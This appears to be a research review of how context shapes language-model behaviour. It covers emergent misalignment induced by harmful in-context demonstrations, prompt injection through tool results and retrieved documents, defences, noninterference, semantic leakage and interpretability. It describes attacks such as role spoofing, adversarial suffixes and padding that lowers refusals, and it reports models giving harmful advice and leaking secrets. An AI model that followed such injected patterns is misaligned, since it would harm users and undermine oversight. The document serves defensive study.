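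Claude Opus 4.8 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Incoherent answers stayed in the total and counted as not misaligned.

With financial advice, 30.6 per cent of answers were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6 per cent after documents, a gap of 30.0 points. With sports advice, the rate after documents was 0.8 per cent and the gap was 31.6 points. The gap was positive for all ten sets of answers in both subjects and ranged from 11 to 44 points. If the presentation made no difference, each gap would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and the probability that all ten had the same sign would be 2/1,024, or about 0.2 per cent.

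Some of the 64 questions touch on money or physical risk, so bad answers to them might not indicate broad misalignment. On the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine, crime or vulnerable people, the rates were almost the same as on all 64, at 28.6 against 1.1 per cent for finance and 31.4 against 1.4 per cent for sports.

Liu and colleagues also tried 35 new questions, chosen to bring out bad traits, in four layouts. After demonstrations, 53 to 68 per cent of answers were now misaligned. After documents, no answers were misaligned in seven of the eight combinations of layout and subject, and 11.4 per cent were misaligned in the other. One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home when it had seen the demonstrations, but suggested learning a few phrases of the language when it had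 seen the documents.

Human raters checked 320 answers from the main experiment without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They found misalignment in 31.3 per cent of the answers after financial demonstrations and in none after financial documents. For sports, the figures were 26.3 per cent after demonstrations and 1.3 per cent after documents. Such checks are important because the measured rate depends on the judge. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers from fine-tuned models with different judges and thresholds, and the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. A difference of that size couldn't explain a gap of 30 points, but it could matter for the smaller effects in other models.

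### What makes Gemini continue

Demonstrations differ from documents in several ways, including the question-and-answer layout and the heading above the text. Liu and colleagues presented the same eight financial answers in eight ways to find out which of these differences mattered.

| How the prompt presented the harmful answers | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0 |
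| Documents without a heading | 0 |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0 |
| Questions and answers, labelled as case reports | 0.8 |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9 |
| The same log, with a request to continue in its style | 52.3 |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0 |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when a label marked the answers as mistakes or as someone else's. When told to imitate the documents, Gemini gave misaligned answers more often than it did after the demonstrations.

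To test whether the request to continue lowered the scores by itself, Liu and colleagues paired it with safe documents, each within two words of the length of its harmful counterpart, and asked the 35 unrelated questions. The request had a large effect only when combined with harmful text. Safe documents with the request led to misaligned answers 0 per cent of the time. Harmful documents without the request did so 0 per cent of the time for finance and 1.4 per cent for sports, but with the request the rate was 54.3 per cent for both.

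Liu and colleagues conclude that harmful content is necessary, but that is too strong as a general rule. In their own experiments, demonstrations that stated common false beliefs raised misalignment by 16.4 points, although the beliefs were not harmful advice. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, used even milder material: questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music, each of them innocuous. After about six of these, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time. After about ten, its average alignment score on five unrelated questions had fallen from about 92 to 53. (On a broader set of 38 questions, the fall was smaller, from about 91 to 74.)

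The facts were harmless, but together they pointed to a harmful character. The Bayesian account predicts that such examples will make the model more likely to adopt that character, and Bigelow and colleagues' formula fitted the model's increasing adoption of Hitler's identity well. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names caused essentially no change in persona, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples must match a coherent character that the model knows well from pretraining.

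### Assistant turns and tool results

All the presentations in the table above were text inside one user message. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues used real role tags and placed the harmful answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the results of tool calls. The user's last message either asked the model to continue the pattern, attitude and decision rule of those answers or did not. The table below gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the 35 new questions. Each percentage is based on 105 answers.

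| Model and subject | Assistant turns, no request | Assistant turns, request | Tool results, no request | Tool results, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0 | 35.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0 | 19.0 | 0 | 1.9 |

To measure how much the role mattered, Liu and colleagues took the effect of the request on assistant turns and subtracted its effect on tool results:

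(assistant with request − assistant without) − (tool with request − tool without)

Gemini followed the history in assistant turns and in tool results about equally, with a difference of 2.9 points in finance and 0 in sports. Grok largely resisted the tool results, and its difference was 34.3 points in finance and 17.1 in sports. Asked how society should treat criminals, Grok recommended executing them all immediately when the harmful answers were in assistant turns, but declined to continue the pattern when they were in tool results. The evidence for Grok is less certain than the size of the difference suggests, because the questions came from only seven groups and the difference was not statistically significant in either subject after a correction for multiple tests.

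The judge probably missed many misaligned answers here. A human rater found all 11 sampled answers from Gemini misaligned when the user had asked it to continue, but the judge had flagged only two. The rater found no misalignment in the five sampled answers Grok gave after seeing tool results and being asked to continue.

The low figures for assistant turns without a request are more surprising. On the same 35 questions, demonstrations had made more than half of Gemini's answers misaligned, but the same advice in its own earlier turns made at most 4.8 per cent misaligned. On the Bayesian account, the assistant's own turns should be the strongest evidence of its character. The demonstration prompts ended with an empty slot for the next response, which may have led the model to complete a pattern. In an ordinary conversation, it may answer the next question as it was trained to. Liu and colleagues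 did not vary the empty slot by itself, so this explanation is a guess.

The experiment also leaves out a case that matters a great deal for the strong claim. The request to continue came from the user, so Gemini changed its behaviour because the user told it to follow the tool results, not because the tool results demanded it. Text that carries its own demand is prompt injection. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that tool text can pass for a user's message in frontier models if it imitates one, so a role tag is not a secure boundary. (Role probes, which Ye and colleagues trained on models' activations, test whether a model registers the tag at all.)

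### Retrieved documents and a system message

Many applications search a collection of documents and put the best matches into the context. Liu and colleagues built such a collection from equal numbers of harmful and safe documents and retrieved eight for each question. Harmful documents made up 26 per cent of the results for finance and 46 per cent for sports. When the prompt presented the results as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers 1.0 per cent of the time on finance questions and 2.6 per cent on sports questions. When the prompt asked Gemini to follow the behaviour in the same documents, the rates were 18.8 per cent for finance and 54.5 per cent for sports.

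These questions were about finance and sports, so the unsafe answers do not count as emergent misalignment. The effect was weaker on other subjects. On the full set of 64 questions, the financial documents led to seven misaligned answers out of 256 with the request and none without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sports documents led to 11 misaligned answers, but only 22 answers were coherent enough to score.

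A system message could stop the effect. Liu and colleagues wrote user messages that contained harmful answers and either a direct instruction to continue their pattern or a false claim that they were authoritative demonstrations. They ran each message with and without a system message that described the material as untrusted evidence. Without the system message, 40.0 to 56.2 per cent of Gemini's answers were misaligned. With it, none of the 105 answers in each of the four combinations of attack and subject was misaligned, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 3.5 per cent.

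A defence like this would be of little use if the model ignored the material altogether. In a separate test, the material contained a verification code that appeared nowhere else, and Gemini had to report it while an attack tried to make it give a false one. Without a defence, Gemini reported the right code in only 15 of 64 cases under one of the attacks. With every version of the defence, it did so in all 64, so it could use information from the text without adopting the behaviour in it.

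But the attacks were fixed in advance. Nobody reworded them after seeing the defence or spread them over several turns, as a determined attacker would, and Liu and colleagues do not present the message as a general defence against injection. The system message also changed two things at once, because it described the text as evidence and did so with higher authority than the user. (Developers can also train models to resist instructions in untrusted text, which raises the question of what that training costs in useful learning from context.)

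### Models that showed no effect

Several models gave no misaligned answers after either demonstrations or documents. The table shows the results for financial advice.

| Model | Answers per version | Demonstrations (%) | Documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 640 | 30.6 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 128 | 10.9 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 128 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
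| Qwen3.5 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

The order is similar to the one Afonin and colleagues found. The null results are strong evidence against any claim that harmful examples reprogram language models in general. In GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, neither the documents nor the demonstrations had a measurable effect, so framing does not always explain why documents were safe in these experiments.

Thirty-two answers are too few to rule out a small effect. Kimi's rate after demonstrations of false beliefs was 6.2 per cent. If the answers were independent, a model with that rate would have about a 13 per cent chance (0.938³²) of giving 32 acceptable answers in a row. Another limitation is that Opus 4.8 judged its own answers.

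Liu and colleagues also tested open-weight Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using between 8 and 128 examples. Demonstrations had no consistent advantage over documents, and most of these models refused or became incoherent instead of adopting the reckless pattern. The highest rates came from Qwen3-32B with 128 examples of sports advice, where 9.6 per cent of coherent answers showed this pattern after demonstrations and 7.7 per cent after documents.

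More examples didn't raise the rate in Gemini either. With one set of financial advice, the rate was about 40 per cent for two to eight demonstrations and only 7.8 per cent for 64, while refusals became more common. This is the opposite of the steady rise in many-shot jailbreaking. Liu and colleagues point out that one set of examples can't show whether the number of examples or their content and length caused the fall.

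Open models can evidently pick up malice from demonstrations when the examples are more blatant. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, gave four open models, including Qwen3.5-27B, eight demonstrations of openly evil answers to broad questions. The models' answers to ordinary user requests then scored an average of 17.5 out of 100 for evilness, compared with 27.7 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 49.9 under a system prompt that told them to be evil. Liu and colleagues had used narrow bad advice, and found no consistent spread to other topics in open models.

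### Instruction following or a change of character

Gemini may simply have been following instructions, although the name "emergent misalignment" suggests that a model's values have changed. A model that follows instructions will give reckless advice when the prompt asks it to imitate reckless advice, and safe advice when the prompt asks it to imitate safe advice. Liu and colleagues concede that ordinary instruction following predicts this result. They also found that a description of a misaligned persona, with no examples, made 68.8 per cent of Gemini's answers misaligned in the financial version. Gupta and colleagues list instruction following and role-play among the simpler explanations that studies of misalignment often fail to rule out.

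The demonstrations fit this reading less well, because they contained no explicit request. Still, a list of eight answers followed by an empty slot is a well-known way to tell a model what to do, and few-shot prompting depends on it. This implicit request doesn't specify how widely the pattern should apply. Gemini's recklessness could have been limited to investments, but it extended to answers about loneliness and philosophy.

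Measurements inside models give the simpler reading some indirect support. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether models that play historical figures also come to represent those figures' false beliefs as true. Prompts and examples in the context changed what the models said but had little effect on this internal measure. Emergent misalignment from fine-tuning changed it much more. However, the contexts held biographical facts, so the result may not apply to contexts that contain bad advice.

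Li and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave more evil answers to requests that the original model represented as similar to the training data. With the evil demonstrations, the models on average gave fewer evil answers to the more similar requests. This difference is hardly surprising, because similarity was measured against the insecure code, and the demonstrations contained none of it.

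Liu and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in the smaller gpt-oss model. They found a direction in its activations that distinguished requests to continue harmful text from the other conditions. Steering against that direction reduced misaligned answers only slightly, and the effect was no clearer than that of steering along random directions, so they make no claim about the cause.

Whether the model is obeying a request or has taken on a character affects the remedy, though it makes little difference to someone who receives the advice. If the model is obeying, a higher-ranked instruction should override the request, as the system message did in Gemini. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* proposes testing whether deployed models continue misaligned behaviour. It suggests that this continuation may be an easier problem than misalignment itself, because it has to pass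 through text or other traces that people can observe.

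## Whether text irrelevant to the task can be without effect

In the attention formula, each token's weight is an exponential divided by a sum of exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every token that an attention unit can see gets some share of its attention. If the one token that matters has a score of 10 and an irrelevant token has a score of 0, the irrelevant token gets e⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁰), or 0.0045 per cent. A designer can hide tokens from a layer, as in the short-range layers of gpt-oss, but softmax itself excludes nothing. (The extra term that lets a gpt-oss unit attend to nothing can push the other weights close to zero, but they reach it only if the computer rounds them off.)

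Whether irrelevant text can be without effect depends on what counts as an effect. Such text may change the probabilities of the next token, the token the software picks, or the action an agent takes, such as sending an email or refusing a request. Suppose a model has to label a restaurant review and gives "positive" a score of 4 and "negative" a score of 2. Softmax turns these scores into a probability of 88.1 per cent for "positive". If a bread recipe elsewhere in the context narrows the gap between the scores from 2 to 1.9, the probability falls to 87.0 per cent. Software that always picks the more probable token would still write "positive" unless the recipe closed the gap completely.

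If the software draws tokens at random, the same recipe changes about one draw in 90. In a reply of 100 tokens, where every choice is equally close, the chance that no token changes is about a third. Actions are usually more stable than wording, because an agent can refuse to send the email in many different words.

### Why the probabilities almost always change

A token with a positive attention weight may still leave the output probabilities unchanged, because the contributions of several tokens could cancel out. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer they almost never cancel exactly. For any two different prompts, the proof considers the squared distance between the vectors that the model computes at the last token. This squared distance is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a type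 that is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area on a sheet of paper. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Weights drawn at random therefore avoid the zero set with probability one, and any finite number of ordinary training steps preserves this.

The model computes its next-token probabilities from that last vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extended the proof to these probabilities. So the weak claim, that adding any text changes the probability of some next token, is in theory true of almost every transformer.

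There are exceptions, such as a model in which someone has deliberately given two vocabulary entries the same vector. The proofs also treat weights and activations as exact numbers, whereas computers round them. But when Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts in real models, no two prompts produced the same last vector. Rounding the weights to four bits produced no matches either. Neither proof sets a minimum size for the change.

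Some changes that no reader would notice can still be detected. Hu and colleagues told a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then searched for the system prompt that best predicted 10,000 of these continuations. In 18 of 20 attempts, the prompt they found named the right animal. The original prompt was partly relevant to the task, though, because it told the model to let its love for the animal show in its answers.

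### Noninterference

Computer security has a term for the complete absence of an effect. Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, originally meant that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. A version for prompt injection requires that untrusted inputs make no difference to protected outputs. If s is the trusted instructions, u and u′ are any two untrusted texts, and "control" is the protected part of the output, such as whether an agent sends an email, then

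control(s, u) = control(s, u′) for all u and u′

*AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for the security of agents, adapts noninterference in a similar way.

Noninterference rules out many useful agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's free times, and so has to reveal private information in response to emails from strangers. Dongol therefore compares such an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards, but a model that never obeys untrusted text. An injection counts as a leak only if it reveals something that no email could have obtained from the reference agent. If a stranger writes "send your calendar" and the assistant obeys, this is not a leak, because the stranger learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed. The assistant does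 leak information if it also obeys an instruction to include a password reset code.

### The inseparability theorem

Some researchers have asked whether a language model can satisfy even a weaker property than noninterference. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, call theirs Semantic-Faithful Control:

if u and u′ mean the same, then control(s, u) = control(s, u′)

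The protected outputs are decisions to refuse, to use a tool, to write to memory and to route a request under one policy or another. A model may refuse a request because it is harmful, but its decision must not depend on whether the request is in plain English or in an encoding such as base64, or on whether a meaningless string follows it. The definition compares probabilities, so even a small effect is a violation, such as a meaningless string raising the chance of a refusal from 2 to 3 per cent.

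The theorem covers models in which trusted and untrusted text go through the same network, no unforgeable mechanism keeps them apart, and the protected decisions come from that network. Ordinary chat models meet all three conditions, since role tags are only tokens.

The argument begins with the difficulty of telling the two kinds of text apart. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible test based on the network's vectors is wrong with probability

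½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text never produce the same vectors and 0 if they produce them equally often. With a TV of 0.9, the best test is wrong 5 per cent of the time. For single tokens the overlap is certain, since "the" starts with the same vector in a system prompt as on a web page. For the later layers, where a vector also carries information from the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap.

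Next, they point out that attention gives untrusted tokens a positive weight when the network computes the protected decisions. Finally, every request can be paraphrased or encoded in an enormous number of ways, and training can cover only finitely many of them. Good behaviour on those does not guarantee the same behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a network can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control or, therefore, perfectly prevent prompt injection.

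The proof relies mostly on the point about finite training, which applies equally to a spam filter. This point shows that training on examples can't certify a model, but not that any particular model fails. The proof's conclusion that the equation fails for some pair of texts therefore doesn't follow from the lack of a guarantee. Hu and colleagues' result comes closer to showing an actual failure, because two wordings of a request almost surely lead to different next-token probabilities. The difference might still be minute, or might not affect the protected decisions.

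The theorem also does not bound the size of the effect. Its only numerical bound is on how often a test confuses trusted with untrusted text. Another proposition states that almost any change in the part of the network that computes a decision will alter the output probabilities, but the effect can be arbitrarily small.

Pant and colleagues tried five known injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, using a system prompt for a financial service with strict rules about refusals. Both models refused the harmful requests every time, so their actions did not change, but their replies varied in length, framing and warnings. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this variation does not strictly violate their property. For a clear violation, they cite earlier attacks in which a meaningless string at the end of a harmful request turned a refusal into compliance. Some irrelevant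 text can therefore change a model's actions, but much of it does not, as with the harmful documents that left Gemini's answers almost unchanged.

### Designs that the theorem does not cover

The theorem does not apply to a system that breaks any of its three conditions. Such a system could process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks with a narrow connection between them, block attention from the protected computation to untrusted tokens, or attach a permanent mark of origin to every token's vector. Pant and colleagues give the example of ASIDE, an experimental design in which instructions and data have different vectors from the first layer onwards. A system that breaks a condition may still lack the property. For example, a network that receives reliable marks of origin still has to learn to act on them.

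Another option is to let a separate program decide which actions to allow. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present a small formal language for writing agents. They proved a noninterference theorem for every agent written in it and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The guarantee comes from the program that calls the model, and one version holds even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs.

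Dongol proved a related result for agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted. Suppose a monitoring program permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. If each injection can trigger only one tool call, and the model's decision to obey does not depend on secrets, then no message reveals more to the attacker than it would with the reference agent. For example, an agent might look up an account number and then summarise an email that tells it to open a web address containing that number. The model may try to obey, but the monitor has already withdrawn the tool for opening web pages. An attacker who can also time the messages is a harder case.

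This also prevents an agent from answering the email when that is its task. Dongol points out that a monitor that blocks every action would also pass the test, so developers have to check separately that the agent still does its job. These guarantees apply only to what the surrounding program lets through. The email still changes the probabilities inside the model and may change the summary.

### Semantic leakage

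Measurements are needed to find out how much irrelevant text changes a model's output. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the text "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". They call this semantic leakage, meaning that a word in the prompt influences the output through its associations even when the word is irrelevant to the answer.

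The leak rate is measured by comparing pairs of completions, one generated with the first sentence, which mentions the irrelevant concept "yellow", and one without it. A separate model or a human rater judges which completion is closer in meaning to the concept. A pair scores 1 if the completion generated with the sentence is closer, 0 if the other is closer and 0.5 if they tie. The leak rate is the average score, which would be about 50 per cent if the concept made no difference. If the completion generated with the sentence were closer in 70 of 100 pairs and the other in 20, with 10 ties, the rate would be 75 per cent.

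Across 109 prompts, the 13 GPT and Llama models had leak rates of 67 to 78 per cent on one measure of similarity and 73 to 86 per cent on another. Instruction-tuned Llama models mostly leaked more than their base versions. The leak rate measures how often a concept shifts the output, not how far. Gonen and colleagues also chose concepts with strong associations, so the rates do not apply to irrelevant text in general.

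A model might connect a man's favourite colour with his job because it is inferring what he is like. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this explanation by attaching the detail to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models, most of them with 3 to 8 billion weights, still had leak rates above 50 per cent. Four leaked more than they did when both sentences were about the same person.

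Chen and colleagues also measured the size of a shift by comparing sentences such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" with neutral ones. In four models without instruction tuning, engaging with something stereotypically male or female shifted the log odds of the matching pronoun by 0.81 on average. When the thing was merely present in the scene, the shift was 0.66, enough to turn an even chance into 66 per cent.

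Under the Bayesian account, this happens because a mention of koalas is evidence about what comes next, whoever likes them. A detail that is irrelevant to Michael can still help predict the text. A two-sentence prompt also gives the model little other evidence. Chen and colleagues kept their prompts short to isolate the effect, so its size in a context of thousands of tokens is unknown.

### Secrets that show in unrelated stories

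Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a similar effect in larger models. They gave each model a secret word and asked it to write a short story without revealing or hinting at the word. The same model then read two stories and had to choose the one whose writer had been given a particular word, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. In a second version, they told the writer to avoid everything associated with the word.

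| Model | Told not to reveal the word (% correct) | Told to avoid all associations (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 |

None of the stories contained the secret word, but when the secret was "violin", one model described a slender stringed instrument made of warm amber wood. The scores far below 50 per cent show that avoiding the secret also leaves a trace. When Opus was told to avoid "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at more than ninety. Such stories were so unlike the secret that the reader usually picked the other story, and anyone who knew this could reverse the guess.

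The effect nearly disappeared when the task left little room for choice. With short jokes, the readers scored between 46 and 55 per cent. Opus produced the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so the secret rarely changed the joke, even if it changed the probabilities. With five-paragraph essays, only Llama's clearly revealed the secret.

The instructions made these secrets part of the task, so they are not purely irrelevant text: a model must take account of a word in order to avoid it. The results therefore show how hard it is to remove the effect of text that a model has been told to handle in a certain way. A stray word in a long document might have much less effect.

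### Length and filler

Irrelevant text also makes the context longer, which can itself reduce accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the facts of a problem and the question about them. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 per cent.

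Du and colleagues then removed any distraction by masking the filler, so that the model could not attend to it and only the distance between the facts and the question remained. With 30,000 masked tokens, the accuracy of Llama and of Mistral-7B still fell by 7.9 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task. They conclude that length alone harms performance. If so, even text with an attention weight of exactly zero can have an effect.

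But masking may itself cause damage. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, points out that it leaves a long gap in the numbering of positions, and models never encounter such gaps in training. Liu tested whether five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights could supply a code given in the context by a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its last column compares the typical probability of the right code at 32,000 tokens with the probability without filler.

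| Text around the statement | Accuracy | Probability compared with no filler |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler, visible | 96–99% | 99.6% |
| The same filler, masked | 48–54% | 30% |
| Similar statements with other codes | 11–21% (8,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 0.9% |

Visible filler had almost no effect, but hiding the same filler halved the accuracy. The attention formula may explain why the similar statements did so much damage. If the right statement has a score of 10, a thousand tokens with a score of 0 together take only 4.3 per cent of the attention, but one competing statement with a score of 10 takes half. Most of the loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. In contexts of 2,048 tokens, one such contradiction cut the probability of the right code to about a quarter of its original value. The share of attention remaining on the right statement explained 35 to 58 per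 cent of the variation in the loss, whereas length explained at most 8 per cent. Liu did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed, so this evidence does not establish that the change in attention caused the loss.

A statement that contradicts the answer is relevant to the task, so these results suggest that irrelevant text does little harm to simple retrieval. It may do more harm to reasoning. The same Qwen model answered 59.1 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly without filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, its accuracy was 57.5 per cent for neutral text, 53.9 per cent for masked text and 36.0 per cent for blank space, which Du and colleagues had used as the least distracting filler they could think of. Liu did not test visible filler on these questions at greater lengths, so part of Du and colleagues' finding may still hold. Larger models did better on some tasks.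 In Du and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes in adding up variables, even with 30,000 tokens of blank space.

### Padding and refusals

Irrelevant text can also change what an agent does, for example when stored memories alter its use of tools. To study refusals, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful tasks with simulated tools and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. When the padding was random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80 per cent. The abstract gives its rate as about 10 per cent with 200,000 tokens, but the main text describes it as having halved. GPT-5 refused most of the tasks at every length.

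Pant and colleagues want to protect decisions such as refusals from meaningless variation, but here random tokens substantially changed how often the models refused. Grok's lower refusal rate did not make it more dangerous, because with 200,000 tokens of padding it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also fell, from 80 to 40 per cent. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals; the gibberish around the task may have confused the agent.

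The effect also depended on the kind of padding and where it was placed. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with unrelated fiction and lowest with descriptions of other tasks, which an agent can more easily mistake for its own. Padding before the task hurt performance less than padding after it, perhaps because the task was then closer to the point where the agent began to act.

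## Measurements inside the network: how roles and personas are represented

When padding changes how often an agent refuses a task, the refusal rate alone can't show whether the model misread the task, mistook the source of some text or departed from its usual persona. Researchers can look for the cause in the model's activations, at least when they can download its weights.

### Reading and altering activations

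At every token position, each layer adds its output to a running vector. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from that vector, without changing the language model's weights. A linear probe gives each possible label k a score, wₖ·h + bₖ, where h is the vector and wₖ and bₖ are values the probe learns in training. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

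A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers remove the output of one component (ablation), copy an activation from one run of the model into another (patching) or add a vector to the activations (steering). Any large change can disrupt a network, so a good experiment also makes random changes of a similar size and compares the effects.

### Induction heads

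Much of the early work concerned single attention units, called heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", an induction head attends to "Dursley" and makes that word more likely to come next.

This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before it. The second, the induction head, attends to an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current token and raises the probability that the same token comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, but it can also mislead the model. When induction heads formed during training, models got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage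 where "Mrs Dursley" had already occurred twice.

As a measure of in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues used how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage jumped early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, just as induction heads appeared. One-layer models showed neither change, as one would expect if the mechanism needs two layers. The researchers then altered the architecture so that each key mixed in the key of the token before it:

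new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

where training sets s between 0 and 1. A single layer could now search by the preceding token, and one-layer models gained the advantage too. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of it. For large models Olsson and colleagues had only correlations, and they offered the idea that induction heads explain most in-context learning as a hypothesis.

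### Function vectors

A model that reads "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" can answer "dirty", which copying can't explain because the word appears nowhere in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a few attention heads carry a representation of the demonstrated task that researchers can move to another prompt.

The researchers first recorded each head's average output on prompts that demonstrated a task, such as giving antonyms. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed any rule, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. If the right answer became more probable, that head carried information about the task. They selected the heads with the largest effects (10 of the 448 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights) and added up their average outputs to get the task's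 function vector.

The strongest evidence came from adding this vector at a single layer while the model read a prompt with no examples. Across six tasks, average accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent for GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent for Llama 2 70B. The test included only questions that the model could answer with ten examples in its context. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with an antonym 1.5 per cent of the time without the vector and 55.2 per cent with it.

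Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that it triggers a procedure in the layers that follow rather than containing the answer. This supports the view that examples select something the model learned in training, at least for simple tasks like these. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the vector in a closely related technique differently, as a weighted combination of the demonstrations that acts like one representative example.

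### What later work changed

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. The two groups hardly overlapped, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Earlier researchers who removed induction heads had therefore also removed some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it much more.

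Part of the disagreement came from how in-context learning was measured. In most of the models, induction heads mattered more for the gap between the 50th and 500th tokens, and function-vector heads mattered more for learning a task from examples. Induction heads can also be essential for continuing a sequence. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reduced performance on artificial sequences to chance, while removing random heads had little effect.

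Many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying helps models develop the more abstract mechanism. Copying may not be necessary, however. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), models that were not trained to predict any token an induction head could have predicted developed fewer and weaker induction heads, but still learned tasks whose answers were not in the context.

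Function vectors also turned out to be less abstract than they first seemed. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for the same relation from open-ended questions in English, the same format in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. Vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles to each other. In one test, the researchers added antonym vectors to Llama 3.1 70B as it completed "salty →". The vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts raised the probability of the beginnings of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points.

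A different set of heads represented the relation in much the same way across formats. A vector built from those heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever prompts it came from, although its effect was usually smaller than that of a function vector from matching prompts. So these models represent the abstract relation, but the heads that most influence their answers mix it with the format of the examples.

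The choice of heads isn't unique either. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes another method for choosing ten heads. On one language task, only two of those heads were also chosen by Todd and colleagues' method, but the best vector from each set scored the same.

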